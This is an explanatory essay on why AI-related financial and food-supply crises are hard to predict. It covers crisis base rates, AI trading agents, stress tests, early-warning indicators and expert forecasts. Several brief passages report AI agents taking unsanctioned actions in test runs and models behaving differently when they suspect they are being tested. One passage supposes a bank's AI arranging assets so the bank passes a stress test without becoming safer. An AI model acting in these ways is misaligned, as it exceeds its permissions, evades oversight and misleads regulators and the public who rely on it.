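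The simplest way to estimate a risk is to count past events. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, cite a database in which the typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, suffers a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. If crises strike at random, once every T years on average, the chance of n years without one is:

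e^(−n/T)

Here e is about 2.718. With T at 43, the probability of five years without a crisis is 0.89. If AI had doubled the rate of crises, the probability would be 0.79. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that AI had doubled the rate or left it unchanged would still see a 47% chance of a doubled rate after five quiet years. It would take well over a century without a crisis to bring that down to 5%. A crisis next year would raise a 50% estimate only to about two-thirds, so it wouldn't settle the question either.

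Databases that define crises differently give shorter gaps between crises, some of only 15 to 20 years. Even with a 15-year gap, the five years without a crisis would lower the estimate only from 50% to 42%.

Pooling data from many countries helps, but less than it seems to. If 38 countries each went five years without a crisis, and their crises were independent, that record would be about 80 times more likely if AI had no effect on the crisis rate than if it had doubled it. But crises spread across borders, as in 2008, so 38 countries may amount to only a few independent observations. *Crisis Risk and Risk Management* (Stulz, 2023) found no evidence that crises were becoming more frequent, but there have been so few that a modest increase could easily have gone unnoticed.

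The quiet years also occurred when very few AI agents traded or moved money on their own, so even a long run of such years would be a poor basis for predicting how a market full of agents would behave.

There is even less data on food supply failures. Britain ended rationing in 1954, and its food supply has not failed since. If the chance of failure had been 4% every year, 72 years without one would have happened about one time in 20, so the record does little to rule out any annual chance below 4%. It may also understate today's risk, because shops kept more stock and took more cash for much of that time.

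### Why the last crisis is a poor guide to the next

Danielsson and Uthemann trace every financial crisis to the same three weaknesses: heavy borrowing, a rush for safe assets under stress, and uncertainty about who is in trouble. But the details differ each time, and a machine-learning system has to learn from those details. Before 2008, the most useful data would have described how banks packaged risky American mortgages and which slices they kept, but regulators found this out only after the crisis.

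Finance produces a lot of data, but most of it describes ordinary conditions, as Danielsson points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025). In the 2026 lecture slides for his textbook, he suggests that financial firms care more about survival than profit on perhaps one day in 1,000. A system trained on ten years of daily prices would then have data from two or three such days, possibly all from one crisis.

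The outcome on those days also depends on decisions that no database contains. Central banks often stay vague about whom they would rescue, and the officials in charge change. Those officials may not know what they would do until they face the case.

Data can mislead even about ordinary behaviour, because people adapt to rules based on that data. The economists Robert Lucas and Charles Goodhart both made this argument in the 1970s. Suppose a regulator notices that funds with leverage above 10 often fail, and so caps leverage at 10. Some funds then take the same risks through contracts that don't count as borrowing. Every fund now reports leverage of 10 or less, so the figure no longer helps the regulator tell which funds are in danger.

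Economists usually deal with Lucas's criticism by modelling people's goals, which change less than their habits do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the August meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, argues that the criticism "bites twice" when the traders are AI agents. These agents adapt to new rules faster than people do, and economists can't read their goals from the numbers inside a neural network. Their behaviour may also change when somebody retrains them or rewords their instructions.

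These are good reasons to distrust precise forecasts, but they don't make crises unforeseeable. Danielsson and Uthemann call it almost axiomatic that crises surprise the authorities, who would otherwise have prevented them. But in his slides, Danielsson also blames a lack of political will, so officials must sometimes see a danger and fail to act. Crises that officials prevent don't appear in the record, which makes crises in general look more surprising than they are. The owners of AI traders also still want profit and survival. Those goals were enough for the coordination model to show which conditions make a run more likely, though not when one would start.

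### One agent tested, thousands untested

A bank can test its own agent thoroughly and still not know what will happen when many firms use similar ones. American funds had a similar problem in the 1980s with a strategy called portfolio insurance. As share prices fell, a fund using the strategy sold share futures according to a formula to limit its losses. This works for one fund in a large market, because its selling hardly moves the price. By October 1987, investors were using it to protect at least $60 billion of shares. On 19 October many of them tried to sell as the market fell, and the Dow Jones index lost 22.6%. Economists disagree about how much of the fall the strategy caused, but testing it on a single fund could not have revealed the danger of many funds selling together.

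A small difference in one firm can also change what the whole group does. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with an example about a riot, and the same reasoning applies to funds. Suppose there are 100 funds. The first sells as soon as it hears bad news, the second sells once one fund has sold, the third once two have, and so on. Bad news then makes all 100 sell. But if the second fund waits for two sellers instead of one, the first fund sells and no others follow. A regulator who tested each fund separately would find the two markets almost identical, and a tiny error in measuring the second fund would lead the regulator to predict the wrong outcome.

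Few real markets are so finely balanced. If 60 of the funds sold as soon as they heard the news, a regulator could predict a large fall without knowing much about the other 40. Leveraged exchange-traded funds publish what they will do, but most hedge funds keep their strategies secret so that rivals can't trade ahead of them. A regulator could require funds to disclose their strategies in confidence, but the information would soon be out of date. If 100 funds each replaced their AI model every six months, on evenly spread dates, half would have a new model by the end of a three-month test.

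Changing an AI agent's model can affect its behaviour more than changing its instructions. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a small market in which Claude agents swapped books on behalf of the company's employees. The researchers then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. Swapping books is much simpler than trading bonds, but the result suggests that a firm that upgrades its model can't assume the old instructions will produce the old behaviour.

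Simulations of whole markets have the same weakness. Brunnermeier expects their results to change with the model version, the wording of the instructions and the tools an agent has, so he recommends using simulations to explore scenarios, not to forecast. Two AI designs behaved very differently in the earlier simulated runs, which supports his caution. BIS intends Project Logos to produce a reusable simulated market, so central banks could repeat their tests as new models come out.

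Tests can also miss rare behaviour. Brunnermeier reports that in one evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Behaviour that common is easy to find. But if an agent misbehaves only once in 1,000 runs, there is an 89% chance that it won't misbehave in any of 122 test runs. If a bank then ran the agent 10,000 times a day, it would misbehave about ten times daily.

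Some AI models also behave differently when something suggests they are being tested. Researchers showed this in artificial situations designed to bring it out, so nobody knows how common it is in ordinary use. For Brunnermeier, this behavior means passing a test before release may be weaker evidence of how a model will behave afterwards.

Two economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, warn that trading systems that keep learning without human oversight are very hard to predict under stress, according to Paperjam. Such a system may have changed since its last test even if its owner has not replaced it.

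### Attackers who choose the place and the day

Past frequency is a better guide to accidents than to attacks, because attackers search for weak points. Suppose a company has 100 computer systems, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw that would let an attacker in. An attacker who tries one system at random has a 1% chance of success, but one who can check all 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one flaw. AI makes it easier to check every system, so the company's past record of break-ins may understate its risk even if its systems haven't changed.

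Attackers can also choose the day. An attack that banks could handle in a calm week might be much more harmful in a financial crisis, when their staff are already busy finding cash. According to Danielsson's slides, people in a crisis may also take a missing payment as a sign that the bank is insolvent rather than that its computers are down. If one trading day in 1,000 is that tense, a serious accidental outage that happens once a year will fall on such a day about once in 1,000 years. An attacker can wait for the next tense day, because anyone can see from market prices when banks are under stress.

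This argument is weakened by the risk that an attacker who waits will lose access. If that risk is 5% each month, because the victim may fix the flaw or discover the intrusion, the chance of still having access after four years is only about 9%. Criminals who want a ransom also have little reason to wait for a crisis. The argument is strongest for governments, which have the resources to maintain many ways in. Danielsson suggests that governments could even create the stress themselves, for example by disabling a smaller bank first. No known attack has worked like this.

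He also warns that success can make defenders overconfident. Each attack that banks absorb on a calm day seems to confirm that they can handle attacks of that size, but it doesn't show what the same attack would do on a bad day.

### Weak points that people can find in advance

An attacker's freedom to choose also makes some targets easier to predict, because attackers tend to choose weak defences and defenders can look for those too. Researchers had warned about the refrigeration controllers before the attacks of October 2026, and could see the danger without knowing when an attack would come.

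An engineer does not need to know when a 40-tonne lorry will arrive to say that a bridge will not hold it. Similarly, a regulator can already count the banks that depend on one cloud company, and a supermarket can already check whether its staff can dispatch lorries by hand.

There are too many weak points to watch. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that the financial system is so complex that supervisors can monitor only a small part of it, and that monitoring all of it would produce mostly false alarms. Hackers have used only a small share of the software flaws that researchers publish. Knowing the weak points therefore isn't enough to predict which one will cause the next failure.

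The difficulty of prediction hardly matters for a cheap safeguard. Suppose an attack on a shop's freezers would cost €40,000, and protecting their controller costs €200. Protection is worth buying if the chance of an attack over the controller's lifetime is more than 0.5%, so the shopkeeper doesn't need to know whether that chance is 2% or 20%. An accurate forecast matters far more for expensive safeguards, such as a second computer system for a bank or several months of grain for a country.

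### Stress tests and rehearsals

A stress test examines what would happen if something went wrong, without estimating how likely that is. Members of Parliament on the Treasury Committee had called for AI-specific tests, and the Bank of England now plans to include the most advanced AI in its 2027 test of how firms cope with cyberattacks and other disruptions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In October 2026 an industry group rehearsed the failure of a global cloud provider, and the authorities scheduled a December exercise on coordinating their response to several AI-related incidents at once.

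These exercises are good at finding practical problems, such as a backup that takes two days to load when the bank has promised to be running again in one, but they can't reveal a danger that nobody thought to include. Danielsson's point about timing also suggests that they should simulate markets that are already falling, because a bank might pass in calm conditions and fail on the day an attacker would choose. Since the Bank tests financial firms, a good result wouldn't show whether supermarkets could take orders during the same cloud failure.

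The Bank also has a newer test of how firms affect one another, called the system-wide exploratory scenario. Firms say how they would respond to a shock, the Bank works out the combined effect of those responses, and the firms then respond to that effect. This could catch some of the herding that separate tests miss. The current exercise covers private markets, where companies raise money away from public exchanges. Its scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). AI was one option for the next exercise, but in October the Bank had not decided.

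An exercise like this still depends on people predicting what their firms would do. Danielsson and Uthemann propose linking the authorities' AI directly to the firms' AI, so that officials could run a scenario on the firms' systems over many rounds. That would be faster and would test the systems that actually trade. But if the authorities and the firms used the same underlying model, their systems could all miss the same danger, and officials might take the matching results as evidence that the danger wasn't there.

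Firms can also arrange their assets to pass a test without becoming safer. Suppose a test assumes that corporate bonds lose 20% of their value and government bonds lose 5%, and a bank fails if it loses more than £10 million. A bank with £100 million of corporate bonds would lose £20 million and fail. Its AI could replace them with the highest-paying government bonds, issued by a country in financial trouble. The bank would then lose only £5 million in the test, but those bonds might fall by 25% in a real crisis. This could be legal, and AI is well suited to finding such gaps in long, detailed rules. Supervisors could make this harder by changing the scenarios without warning. Brunnermeier favours simpler and stricter rules, which leave less to exploit but also restrict some harmless activity.

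The scenario work that Breeden described to Parliament is meant to ensure that the Bank's stress tests cover a wide range of ways AI could affect the economy. AI could generate many more scenarios, but Danielsson advises caution because language models tend to produce false information when relevant data is scarce, as it is for crises.

### Early-warning indicators

Economists use indicators to detect a crisis while it is building. Chen and Svirydzenka (2021), in *Financial Cycles*, studied 59 economies and found that signs of overheating appear early enough to be useful, and that combining them gives warning many years ahead. In rich countries, the best signs were share prices and how far output exceeded the economy's normal capacity. In emerging economies, they were share prices, property prices and unusually high lending.

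Stulz likewise concludes that a financial crisis is much more likely after rapid growth in lending combined with high asset prices, though other kinds of crisis seem unpredictable. *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), by Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson and colleagues, found that the chance of a crisis within three years was about 40% after such a boom, compared with about 7% in normal times. This is the best evidence against the view that every crisis is too unusual to foresee.

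Even a good indicator gives many false alarms when crises are rare. At the typical OECD rate, 430 years of data would include ten crisis years. An indicator that flags eight of those ten and wrongly flags 10% of the other 420 years gives 50 alarms, of which 42 are false. A central bank can tolerate this if its response is mild, such as asking banks to hold a little more capital. False alarms would be more dangerous if trading firms built the same indicator into their AI systems and sold whenever it gave an alarm, because the selling could cause a real fall in prices.

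These indicators measure high share prices and heavy borrowing, so they suit one of AI's risks well, a collapse in debt-financed AI investment. They aren't designed to find a flaw in a cloud company's software, or to show that 50 funds with modest borrowing use the same model. Watching each risk separately can also understate the danger of several problems happening at once, which the Bank of England thought had become more likely by November 2026. The equivalent indicator for food is the level of grain stocks, which shows how well the world could cope with a bad harvest but not whether supermarkets' ordering systems will keep working.

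### What experts expect

Some researchers ask people how likely a catastrophe is. In 2022 Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting on shorter-term questions. The researchers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would cause one by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

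Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. None of these figures is an estimate for food or finance. A six-month collapse of payments would count as a catastrophe in this report but would probably kill far less than a tenth of humanity.

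The tournament's short-term questions give some idea of how accurate the forecasters have been. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more, but this doesn't show that the specialists are right about catastrophe. Forecasting AI's mathematical ability is different from forecasting whether banks, governments and shops will cope with AI. The institute also found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

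No one can build a track record of predicting catastrophes, because a forecaster who puts the yearly chance at 1% and another who puts it at 0.1% will both seem right almost every year. Forecasters are more useful on questions that will be answered soon, such as whether a cloud outage will stop card payments at a large supermarket chain for a whole day in 2027. Comparing their forecasts with the outcomes on a few dozen such questions each year would show whose judgement about these systems to trust, at least for smaller, more frequent failures.
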